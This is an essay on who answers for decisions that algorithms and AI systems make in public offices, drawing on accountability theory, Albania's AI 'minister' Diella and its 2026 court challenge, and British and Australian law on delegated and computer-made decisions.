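# Who Is Answerable When a Machine Decides in a Public Office

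## Office, decision and accountability: what the words mean

Public bodies use algorithms to make, or help make, decisions that the law entrusts to officials, such as who receives a benefit, which buildings a fire department inspects first and how long a convicted person spends in prison. Some of these systems apply rules that a programmer wrote. Others use machine learning to derive rules from records of past cases, and often nobody can state those rules in words. When a system errs, a person may lose their income or liberty through a decision that no official considered. Lawyers, philosophers and scholars of public administration have written about who should answer for such errors. They use the words "office", "responsibility" and "accountability" in different ways, so people can argue about who is "responsible" for a machine's mistake while meaning different things by the word.

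### Public office

A public office is a role to which the law attaches powers and duties for particular purposes. The office holder is the person to whom the law gives those powers. A tax inspector, unlike her neighbour, may demand to see a stranger's accounts, but she loses that power when she leaves the post.

The political theorists Ceva and Ferretti (2021), in *Upholding public institutions in the midst of conflicts*, treat a public institution as a system of such roles. Each role has a mandate that sets out what its holder must and may do, and the mandate derives from the institution's raison d'être, the ideals for which people set it up. The roles interlock, so nobody can do their job properly unless the others do theirs. Ceva and Ferretti conclude from this dependence that office holders owe one another an account of how they use their powers, and that this account must show that their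 reasons for acting fit the mandate. They call this office accountability.

*Automating anticorruption?* (Ceva and Jiménez, 2022) describes an officer in a job centre who has the power to contact candidates for vacancies. When a post for an interpreter comes up, the officer contacts an acquaintance who has the right skills but also owes the officer money, so that the wages will repay the debt. The officer breaks no clear rule and the public loses nothing. Yet no description of the mandate includes collecting private debts, and the officer's superior, who has to write the activity report, cannot justify the choice. On this account, an office holder needs not only a correct outcome but also a reason that the mandate allows, and must be able to give that reason to colleagues whose work depends on it.

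### Accountability and its forums

Ceva and Ferretti accept that office holders also answer to enforcement authorities and to citizens, but their theory is mainly about relations inside the institution. For accountability to people outside it, such as refused claimants and members of parliament, scholars of public administration have been converging on a narrow definition by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. Busuioc's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applies that definition to algorithms.

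*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the account. The actor may then face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or an electorate, or sometimes just a superior or a journalist. Busuioc divides the process into three phases: information, explanation or justification, and consequences.

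The definition is deliberately narrow. An agency that publishes all its files is transparent, but it is not accountable in this sense until a specific body examines the files and asks questions. Consulting the public before making a policy does not count either, since an account concerns what the actor has already done. Control is broader than accountability, because a minister can control an agency by giving it orders without asking it to justify anything.

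Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it being held to account would be no different from volunteering information. He replaces "sanctions" with the milder "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. On the looser view, software that printed reasons for each decision would go some way towards being accountable. On Bovens's view it would also have to face possible consequences, and it is hard to see how a fine or a ruined career could be a consequence for a program.

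Public bodies usually face several forums at once. Bovens counts at least five kinds (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), which want different information and judge by different standards. Forums also face the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot find the responsible individual. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself to account. Parliaments tend to start at the top, with a minister or director who takes the blame in public and then settles matters with subordinates in private. Bovens points out that this can be unfair to the person at the top, who may suffer out of all proportion to anything she did. Judging each official by her own contribution is fairer, but it requires the forum to find out who did what.

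### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the ambiguity of the word "responsibility" famous in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who loses his ship. In the version that the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* reprints, the captain holds the winter storms responsible, one court convicts him of negligence, another holds him responsible for the loss of life and property, and the narrator adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: role, causal, liability and capacity. Capacity responsibility is roughly the ability to understand and control one's own conduct. A slightly different division is more useful for public offices, as the example of a minor accident will show.

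Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office reads a payslip that includes a one-off sum of back pay. She mistakes the total for an ordinary month's wage and refuses a claim that the law required her to grant.

Causal responsibility concerns what produced the refusal. The caseworker's misreading caused it, as did, further back, whoever designed a payslip on which back pay is easy to miss. The responsibility that comes with a role consists of duties that existed before anything went wrong. The caseworker had a duty to check income, and her director had a duty to train and supervise her. Moral blame depends on facts about the person. The caseworker may have been careless. But if she had sixty files to clear that day and nobody had ever told her about back pay, most of the blame, if there is any, belongs to whoever organised the work.

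Answerability is the part of accountability that requires people to explain and give reasons, even when they are not at fault. The director owes parliament an explanation even though she never saw the file. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. If the claimant loses her flat because of the refusal and sues, the law may well make the office pay rather than the caseworker.

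Cane (2016) argues in *Role Responsibility* that the responsibility attached to public institutional roles rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. If he is right, a director must answer for a file she never saw, even if no one could have read every file, because she is responsible for how her power is used. The objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control is a strong one against blaming or punishing her. It is much weaker against asking her for an explanation, which is not a punishment. It still has some weight there, because on Bovens's definition the person who gives the explanation may face consequences.

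*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) separates two sides of answerability. Somebody must have a right to demand the reasons for a decision, and the official must be willing and able to reveal them. When the official relies on human subordinates, the ability to give reasons is seldom the main worry.

### Where the machine stands

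A machine may only advise, as when it produces a risk score and a judge passes sentence. The judge is then both the office holder and the decision-maker, meaning whoever or whatever actually settles the outcome of a case. Busuioc (2020) considered this the most common arrangement in the public sector. Even this arrangement can badly strain accountability. She cites a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process in a six-year prison sentence. The trial judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and neither the court nor the defendant knew how the program had calculated it.

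Under a second arrangement, the machine decides in an official's name. Software grants or refuses the claim, and a letter goes out over the director's signature without anyone having looked at the file. The director holds the powers of the office but is not the decision-maker.

A government can also declare that the machine itself holds the office, as Albania's did in September 2025 when it gave an AI system the title of minister. The theory of office set out above does not readily cover this case, since Ceva and Ferretti (2023) describe institutional roles as occupied by persons in *Introduction*, a short summary of their book on political corruption.

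The line between advising and deciding is less firm than it looks. Busuioc points to research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead one to reject it. An official who approves every recommendation in a few seconds is hardly making the decision, even if the formal procedure assigns it to them. Loi and Spielkamp doubt that "fully automated" has a clear meaning, because some human being always controls the automation and is responsible for it. They add that the label is a poor guide to the stakes, since a risk score that merely informs a criminal court may deserve more scrutiny than the fully automatic translation of company news. Both points seem right, but the distinction is still worth keeping as a factual question about each case, namely whether a person considered the file before the outcome was fixed.

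### A benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, a statute gives the director, a named person, the power to decide claims for income support, and she answers for the office to a committee of parliament. An AI system decides 200,000 claims a year in her name, or about 800 each working day. A contractor built the system by training it on past decisions by the office's caseworkers. If the director spent ten minutes on each file, one year's claims would take her about twenty years.

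One claimant's payslip includes back pay. She qualifies for support, but the system rejects her claim. She complains, her member of parliament takes up the case, and the committee summons the director.

The director can give the committee much of the information. If the office kept proper records, she can say when the claim arrived, which income figures went into the system, what result it produced and when the office sent the letter. But the contractor may treat the system's workings as a trade secret, which Busuioc says is a frequent problem with commercial software in government. Even full disclosure may not help much, because nobody can follow a model in which thousands of features contribute to each result.

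She gets stuck at explanation. She can say truthfully why she adopted the system, perhaps because it was cheaper and had done well in trials, and the committee can argue with that account of her own conduct. Asked why this woman's claim failed, she may have nothing to offer except the output. Loi and Spielkamp describe a similar public servant, who ranks job applicants with software she has had too little training to use. She gives her real reasons, but a reasonable questioner should still find them unsatisfactory because she does not understand why the software ranks people as it does. Ceva and Jiménez relay a blunter answer from American court hearings, where officials defending automated decisions said that the computer had done it and they had not.

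If a caseworker had refused the claim, the director could have asked her why. A director's account to parliament relies on the accounts that staff give the director, so accountability inside the office affects accountability outside it. Here a machine refused the claim, and one of those staff accounts is missing.

Software that generates explanations can fill part of the gap. But Busuioc points out that such tools often work by building a simpler model that approximates the original, so the reasons they produce may not be the ones that determined the result. She would rather have public bodies use models simple enough to read, and she cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did with 137. Her survey of the techniques dates from 2020, and a result about reoffending may not carry over to benefit claims. However, the rules on who may claim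 income support are mostly written down already, so a readable program is plausible here. With one, the director could point to the step that counted back pay as wages.

Consequences are easier to arrange than explanations. The committee can censure the director or call for her resignation, and a court can order the office to pay. The claimant can also get redress without anyone knowing why the system refused the claim, because a caseworker can open the file, notice the back pay, grant the claim and pay the arrears. Busuioc insists that administrators must still give reasons when they use automation, and that managers who buy a system are responsible for choosing one that lets them do so.

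But Busuioc also argues that this last phase depends on the two before it, as the example shows. Without an explanation, the committee cannot tell whether the director bought a bad system or a good one that made a rare mistake. Nor can the director tell the committee how many of the other 199,999 claims went wrong in the same way. To find out, somebody would have to estimate the system's performance from a sample of its decisions (evaluation) or establish that the decisions meet an exact statement of the rules (verification), and questioning the director cannot do either.

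## Can a machine hold a public office?

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system called Diella, named after the Albanian word for the sun. Dawn reported his promise that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which public bodies choose suppliers, and would make them "100-percent corruption-free". The government had created Diella with Microsoft earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, its website for public services. According to Fortune (2025), it had helped users with about a million digital inquiries and documents.

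### What the decrees provide

The law behind the announcement is much more modest. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree no. 331 of 12 September and the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, by decree no. 333 of 15 September. Under both decrees, the prime minister is also responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister of artificial intelligence, Diella. The government's English list of the new cabinet includes Diella in Rama's entry, as a virtual "Ministry" rather than a minister.

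On 18 September Rama gave Diella the floor in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him justifying this on the grounds that the decree had made the system part of his own responsibilities. So even on its first appearance Diella depended on the prime minister's right to speak. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

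The decrees name Rama as responsible for Diella, and DW described his responsibility as direct. Some press reports that the government had named nobody as legally responsible were therefore wrong about the system as a whole, but they were closer to the truth about individual decisions. Suppose Diella compares two bids for a road and ranks the worse one first. Rama has to answer for having set up a system that does this. But the decrees leave open whether he, the public body buying the road or the agency maintaining the software owes the losing bidder an explanation, and which of them would have to pay compensation.

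### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the two provisions. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, had given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any statute, and had bypassed the constitutional rules for appointing ministers. The court considered the case on the documents in May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the notice the court issued that day. The court's full reasons followed on 9 November.

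The court did not rule on whether a government may make a machine a minister. It considered three powers under which it might have heard the case and found that none applied.

The court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules. The judges held that these provisions concern one particular person, the appointed prime minister, and do not by themselves create new powers or structures.

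The court can also settle disputes between state bodies over their powers. It accepted that such a dispute may exist even when the bodies concerned deny it. But it held that the 39 members could not bring this one, because they had not pointed to any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The powers in question belonged to the prime minister, the cabinet and parliament. Rama was prime minister, led the cabinet and had a comfortable majority in parliament, so none of the three seemed likely to complain.

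The court can review whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to one. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges' description of the virtual minister as an AI program that is not a real natural person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently. They conclude that the rules on eligibility and incompatible posts do not apply to it. They add that Diella is not a ministry either, since it has no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own.

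Oddly, this last step means that the court could review a president's appointment of a minister who was too young or held a forbidden second job, but not the appointment of a machine. On the court's reasoning, a machine falls so far short of the conditions for office that there is no appointment to review. This makes sense if one looks only at legal effects, because a title without powers takes nothing away from anybody. But it also lets a government call a machine a minister for as long as it likes, provided that the title has no powers.

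The judges still said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. According to Radio Nacional (2026), they also said that responsibility for anything done through AI always remains with the body or official to whom the law gave the power, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. They called for a clear and foreseeable legal framework, especially where an output may affect people's rights, and for human oversight, data protection, safeguards against bias and a way to suspend a system when somebody may have tampered with it. These remarks are the closest thing to a judicial answer on whether a machine can hold a public office. It is less clear how far they bind a later government, since the court dismissed the case without examining the merits and did not need the remarks to do so.

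One judge agreed with the result but thought that the court had gone too far even in its treatment of jurisdiction. The judge thought it was enough to find that the provisions were individual and not normative. Judges may choose which legal rule applies to a request, but they may not change what the request is about, and the applicants had never asked the court to rule on a dispute over powers or on eligibility. The judge also worried that someone who properly raises those questions in future may be told that the court has already decided them.

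Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck out the provisions. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) summarises their argument that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, so an AI system cannot hold the office. They also argued that the presentation of Diella conflicts with the laws that organise the state administration and the cabinet, and so could not be treated as merely a political choice or a matter of image.

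Neither side thought that Diella was lawfully a minister. The majority found that the decrees had changed very little in law. The dissenters looked at how the government had presented the system to the public, and they seem to have noticed a problem that the majority overlooked. A bidder who believes that a minister called Diella rejected her tender may not know whom to question or where to appeal. The court's rule that responsibility stays with the competent body helps her only if she can find out which body that is.

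### What Diella has done in procurement

Rama promised a decision-maker, but a year later the court described an instrument that helps process procurement data faster and more efficiently, with the aim of preventing unlawful acts. There is little evidence that Diella has acted as a decision-maker. Neither 24 Ore nor Radio Nacional mentions any contract that it awarded. Anliker, writing for a Swiss newspaper, describes its task as comparing bids independently using algorithms, and concludes that it does not seem to be effective against corruption. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril judged in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the system was not really part of the government.

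On the best-supported reading, Diella has a real record as a website assistant but, so far, no public record as a judge of tenders. Albania's case therefore shows what happens when a government gives a machine a title, but not yet what happens when a machine settles contested public contracts and a losing bidder demands an explanation.

The National Agency for Information Society, which runs Diella, has come under investigation, and Anliker reports that the system's creators are suspected of fraud. Suspicion does not establish guilt, and misconduct by people at the agency would not show that Diella had ranked any bid wrongly or that anyone had manipulated it.

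The investigation counts against Rama's argument that a machine cannot be corrupt because it takes no salary and has no personal interests. The people who choose its data, write its instructions and control access to it do have personal interests. A dishonest official could favour a bidder by changing the data or instructions, without making the decision herself. Using a machine for the final decision therefore protects a tender only if the people who control the earlier steps cannot be bribed.

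In another case, Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha has sued the government for using her face and voice for Diella without her consent. She had nobody else to sue, because Diella owns nothing and cannot appear in court. Any claim about it has to be brought against a person or a public body.

### An adviser in the Emirates cabinet

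The United Arab Emirates took a more cautious approach. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. It would analyse proposals and give technical advice while ministers were deciding.

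The announcement is evidence of a plan, but it does not show what, if anything, the system has since contributed to a particular decision. An adviser's legal position is still simpler than Diella's, because the ministers decide and answer for the result. Calling the system a "member" does not change this. But if automation bias leads the ministers to approve whatever the system recommends, the arrangement becomes the one Rama promised, even though nobody has announced the change.

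### The argument against machine office holders

The Albanian dissenters relied on a general argument that is much older than Diella. A slide attributed to an IBM training course of 1979 contains a short version: a computer can never be held accountable, so it must never make a management decision. For public office the argument runs like this:

1. Whoever holds a public office must be able to give reasons for decisions, suffer consequences for them and be removed.
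2. A machine cannot do this.
3. So a machine cannot hold a public office.

If the first premise is true, lacking any one of the three abilities is enough to disqualify a machine. A machine that could explain itself perfectly and that anyone could switch off would still be disqualified if it could not suffer consequences. So we should consider each ability separately, and then whether the first premise is true.

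### Giving reasons

The claim that machines cannot give reasons is false if taken literally. A program that applies written rules can print the rule that decided a case. A large language model, which generates text after training on a very large body of writing, can also answer follow-up questions. Kayser-Bril describes Diella as an avatar that runs on such a model.

However, an office requires its holder to act on the reason given, not just to produce a good one. The job-centre officer could truthfully have told his superior that his acquaintance had the right skills, but that was not why he made the call. A machine can go wrong in a similar way without any dishonesty, for instance if one program scores the bids and a language model then writes the justification.

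Human officials also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, sometimes without realising it. A forum can protect the public by testing the official's account. It can question her, read her emails and ask her colleagues. A forum can also test a machine, and in one respect it can do so better. An auditor could rerun a tender with one fact changed, such as the location of a bidder's head office, and see whether the ranking changes. This would not work with an official, because she would remember the first tender and know that someone was watching.

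But such a test shows only which facts affected the result, not whether they should have. Suppose the auditor finds that price counted for 80 per cent of the score and quality for 20. The losing bidder may well ask why quality counted for so little. That question should go to whoever chose the weighting. A language model could write a decent defence of the weighting, but it did not choose it and has no authority to promise a different one next year.

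The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A machine can supply much of the information needed to account for a decision, sometimes more reliably than a person could. It cannot yet take responsibility for the choices behind the decision, because people made them. This is partly due to how governments use machines today, and it could change if a system also set the criteria.

### Suffering consequences

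The argument looks strongest here, because a machine has no salary, career or liberty to lose. The most interesting reply comes from Andy Masley, an essayist who writes about AI, who argues that machines can be corrected more reliably than people. If the purpose of consequences is to improve later decisions, punishment is an indirect method. We threaten officials because we cannot directly repair the thinking that led to a mistake. Engineers can often fix the fault in software, and the fix then applies to every later case.

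Suppose that 2,000 of the claims made to the hypothetical benefits office each year involve back pay, and that human caseworkers misread one such payslip in ten, which leads to 200 wrong refusals a year. After the director sends round a memo, the number falls to 100 a year but no further, because staff forget and new people arrive. The machine wrongly refuses every such claim until somebody notices the error and fixes it, and none after that.

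If somebody notices after a month, the machine has made about 167 errors, fewer than the caseworkers make in their first year. If nobody notices for a year, it has made 2,000, which would take the caseworkers nineteen years. The office can also search the machine's records for every refusal that involved back pay and decide those claims again, which is harder when dozens of caseworkers made the errors. Masley's point is a good one, but its strength depends on how quickly somebody finds the error and whether the repair works. A repair to written rules usually does what the programmer intended, but a model that learned from past cases is less predictable, and retraining it on back pay may disturb its treatment of, say, holiday pay.

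The reply also overlooks that somebody has to look for errors, admit them and pay for the repair, and an agency that has publicly praised its system may prefer not to look. The possibility of consequences gives people a reason to do these things. It also gives a director a reason to tell parliament the truth, since she may lose her post if the committee catches her in a lie. Machines are easy to correct, which makes punishing them less important. But it is, if anything, more important that a particular person has a duty to correct them, because failing to make an easy correction is harder to excuse.

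Another reply compares machines to companies. A company has no body or feelings either, yet courts fine companies, order them to pay compensation and dissolve them, and hardly anyone objects that a company cannot suffer. On this view, we should not require a machine to be able to suffer either.

The comparison does show that the premise is too demanding, because a consequence need not hurt whoever bears it. But fines influence companies because shareholders lose money and directors lose bonuses, and these people change how the company behaves to avoid the next fine. A machine with its own bank account might pay a fine without anything changing. Its designers could train it to avoid losing money, which would give the fine an effect, but an engineer could change the machine's behavior directly and more quickly.

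### Losing the office

Removal is the easiest condition for a machine to meet. A government can switch off a program within hours, and the program has no contract or party faction to protect it. The Albanian court also expects public bodies to be able to suspend AI systems when there is a risk of manipulation.

One complication is practical. The benefits office would need roughly twenty full-time caseworkers to decide its claims by hand. If it dismissed its caseworkers when it bought the system, the director can switch the system off only by leaving claimants without decisions. An office holder is not really removable if nobody else can do its work, but this is a staffing problem that a public body can plan for.

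It is also unclear what removing a machine from office would mean. When a human minister resigns, a particular person leaves, but Diella has a name, a face, a voice and underlying software, and the government could replace any of these separately. If Bisha won her case, Diella might get a new face while the software that handled procurement data stayed the same. The government could also replace the model and keep the face, and the public might never know. A parliament that wanted to remove a machine would have to specify which of these parts it wanted removed. Albania's parliament can only do that through Rama, who is responsible for running the system.

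### Would legal personality change the answer?

Legal personality is the capacity to have rights and duties in one's own name, for instance to own property, make contracts and be sued. The Albanian court relied heavily on the fact that Diella lacks it. A legislature could grant it to a machine, as legislatures did for companies, so this part of the court's reasoning describes current law and not a permanent limit on machines.

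In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for somebody else's benefit. One objection is that a trustee who breaks her duties must compensate the beneficiary, and an AI has nothing to pay with. Solum answered that insurance could cover the loss. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The Commission did not take up the idea.

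Both proposals are mainly about liability. They would usefully give an injured person a fund to claim from, but compulsory insurance for whoever operates the machine could do the same without making the machine a person. Neither proposal would help the claimant who wants to know why the system refused her. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that personality could even make matters worse, because people could use the artificial person as a shield. A public agency that had harmed somebody through its software could tell the victim to sue the software, a separate person with a small fund, instead of the agency.

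Company law suggests that legal personality would not be enough to hold office. Companies are persons in law and can take on demanding roles, including that of trustee. Yet in the United Kingdom the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. One company can be a director of another, but there must always be a human being whom a court can pursue. The Albanian dissenters held the same view of ministers. If Albania gave Diella legal personality, the majority would need a new reason for saying that the eligibility rules do not apply to it, but the dissenters' argument would not change.

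### Must an office holder be accountable?

The argument is weaker than it first appeared, but much of it still stands. Machines can partly supply reasons, can undergo consequences only in a limited sense, and can lose an office quite easily. The first premise, that whoever holds a public office must be able to do all three, remains to be examined, and it has a well-known counterexample.

The British king holds a public office, but nobody can sue him in his own courts, parliament does not summon him to explain himself, and voters cannot dismiss him. The system is still accountable because he acts on the advice of ministers, who answer for what he does. If this arrangement works for a king, it is not obvious why it could not work for a machine.

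Albania's arrangement, with the title attached to Diella and the responsibility to Rama, is similar only as long as Diella decides nothing. When the king signs a law, the ministers who answer for it also chose it and can tell parliament why. Under Rama's original promise, the machine would choose the winner of each tender, and he would answer for choices he had not made and perhaps could not explain. Some statutes create the same division for ordinary officials through deeming rules, which treat a computer's output as the decision of a named person.

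The argument therefore supports the claim that a machine cannot at present answer for an office that carries real powers. Somebody else has to, and it should be a person who had enough control over the decisions to account for them. The argument does not quite prove that a machine cannot hold an office, because a legislature could create a ceremonial post and give it to a machine, much as the Albanian government has done with a title.

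## Whose decision it is in law when a machine makes it

If a machine cannot be held answerable for how it uses the powers of an office, the law has to treat its output as somebody else's act. Judges faced a similar problem long before computers, because ministers have never personally made most of the decisions that statutes assign to them.

### Officials who act as the minister

During the Second World War, a British official requisitioned a factory owned by Carltona, a food company. The company complained that the minister who held the power had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. Lord Greene reasoned that no minister could personally handle all of a department's business, so an official's decision counted as the minister's. The minister was answerable to parliament for that decision, and would also have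 to answer for leaving an important matter to somebody too junior.

This is now the Carltona principle. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, stresses that it does not involve delegation, because the official acts as the minister's alter ego and the decision is in law the minister's, whereas a delegate exercises a power as her own. Daly, in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*, adds that a legislature can displace the principle by requiring the minister to act personally. In 2020, for example, the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had considered the detention order, but the legislation required the Secretary of State to do so himself, so the detention had been unlawful.

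Lord Greene's two reasons for the principle seem to apply to software too. Nobody can personally decide 200,000 benefit claims a year, and a minister can answer to parliament for a program as well as for a clerk. But Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, warned government lawyers not to assume that the principle covers software. In *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), he argued that a public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by machine at all, since the legislators who wrote most statutes never thought about automated decisions.

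I think the warning is right, because Lord Greene could assume that a minister was able to ask an official why she requisitioned a factory, and discipline her if the answer was bad. The director of the hypothetical benefits office could not question or discipline her system in that way. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, also points out that the courts' rules on delegation have already become permissive, and questions whether they are still suitable now that public bodies use algorithms.

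### Keeping an open mind

Anyone with a discretionary power must also be willing to consider the individual case. Lawyers call a failure to do so fettering the discretion. In the leading British case, officials had a policy of refusing grants for industrial equipment that cost less than £25 per item, and British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy in 1970, but only because the officials had been prepared to listen to an applicant with something new to say.

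A minister can also break the rule by letting somebody else decide. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court set the refusal aside because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision.

A machine could cause either fault. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office may waive the repayment of overpaid benefits in cases of hardship, and its system estimates hardship from income and rent. A claimant has just lost everything she owned in a fire. If the form has no place for this, the system cannot take it into account, and an official who only follows the output has not considered it either. iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity* reports that an Australian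 parliamentary committee raised this worry about migration decisions and asked the home affairs minister for assurances that no tool would fully automate discretionary decisions.

Sales thinks the rule may sometimes make it unlawful to use a machine as more than an aid. To stay within the law, an official would have to consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. But he notes that courts increasingly value consistency, and sometimes recognise a right to have a published policy applied to one's case. A machine could apply such a policy more consistently than a hundred caseworkers.

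The rule against fettering matters much less where the official has no discretion. The claimant with back pay on her payslip met the conditions for support, so the office had to grant her claim. Her complaint is simply that the refusal was wrong in law.

### Two statutes about computers

Legislatures can settle the question of legal power by naming computers in the statute. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows the Secretary of State's decisions about benefits and related matters to be made by one of his officers or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

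These words authorise a method of deciding. They do not expressly treat the computer's decision as a particular person's, so section 2 is a deeming rule only by implication. The decision still "falls to be made" by the Secretary of State, and the obvious reading is that it remains his. The officer is responsible for the computer's operation, but that does not mean the officer has considered each claim.

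Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says it automates less than the section allows. It told the law reform charity JUSTICE that it did not make automated decisions and only automated rule-based processing steps. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) found that automation was nevertheless leading to significant errors in many cases, and that a lack of transparency made it hard to understand why. The department's distinction does not help much if a processing step determines the result. If software enters the wrong monthly income and a caseworker then applies the correct threshold to it, the software has in practice decided the claim.

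Section 2 also does little to resolve the problem of fettering. Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article for barristers, warns that a lack of human oversight may still amount to an unlawful fettering of discretion or an unlawful delegation. Permission to use a computer is a good answer to the charge that the wrong entity decided, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody considered a person's unusual circumstances.

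Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 is a full deeming rule. Parliament inserted it in 2001, according to Law Society Journal's *Computer says no*. The current text (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) lets the minister arrange for computer programs, "under the Minister's control", to make decisions and exercise powers under listed parts of migration law. The minister "is taken to have" made any decision that a program makes under such an arrangement. The minister can extend the list by legislative instrument.

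The phrase "is taken to have" usually signals a legal fiction. The law treats the program's decision as the minister's, even if everybody knows that the minister did not make it. When a program decides a visa application, the Act does not require any person to make the decision. A human delegate, by contrast, must personally decide each application, although others may do all the preparatory work.

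The next section, 495B, deals with malfunctions. If an official certificate states that the program was not functioning correctly, the minister may substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant, but has no duty to consider doing so, no matter who asks. An applicant who suspects a malfunction therefore cannot use this section to insist on a correction, though it does not stop her from seeking review of the decision in other ways.

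In practice, the Australian government seems to use these powers more cautiously than it has to. The Department of Home Affairs told The Koala News that computer-assisted processing includes decisions to grant visas, but that a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one (*Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*). This division is sensible because applicants who get their visas will rarely ask why. However, the wording of section 495A does not limit it to favourable decisions, so a later government could change the practice without amending the section.

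### What a deemed decision-maker can say

Suppose a statute like section 495A applied to the benefits office, so that the law treated its director as having refused the claim herself. The claimant asks the director for her reasons.

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, as Sales explains, but a particular statute may require them and courts sometimes imply a duty out of fairness. In *Doody* (1993), a case about how long life prisoners had to serve, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show how his mind was working. The deeming rule makes the refusal the director's, but she cannot show how she reached it, because she never considered the claim and had no reasons for refusing it.

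Unless the program can print the rule it applied, the best the official can do may be to read the file and work out how she would defend the refusal. But she would have formed those reasons after the decision was made. British courts are wary of officials who add or change reasons after someone challenges a decision, because even an honest official may fit the reasons to the challenge.

Sales suggests that courts might be more flexible about later explanations for automated decisions where the office gave none at the time, since producing reasons with each decision could make the system much slower. He thinks courts should still examine such explanations carefully, especially when the official accountable for the system cannot explain its result herself. I would go a bit further. If the director opens the file and finds a good reason to refuse the claim, she has in effect considered it for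 the first time without learning why the machine refused it, and it would be more honest to issue a new decision giving that reason. If she notices the back pay, she should grant the claim, though this doesn't tell her why the machine refused it either.

### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered what happens when there is no deeming rule and a computer produces something that looks like a decision but that no official intended.

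In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed it with Pintarich by telephone, and Pintarich asked him to put the arrangement in writing for his bank.

On 8 December the office sent a letter over a deputy commissioner's name. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by the end of January, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it refused most of his request and demanded another $344,604.90.

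Celantano testified that he had typed some details into a template for bulk letters and had not read the letter before it went out. He could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He had not decided to waive the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000.

A year later the office agreed to waive part of the interest, partly because its letter had misled Pintarich. He went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 to waive the interest and could not make a less generous decision later.

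Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter, on its natural reading, meant the office had accepted the lump sum in full settlement. But they ruled against him, holding that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody at the office had reached a conclusion about the interest. They accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such situations were unlikely to arise very often.

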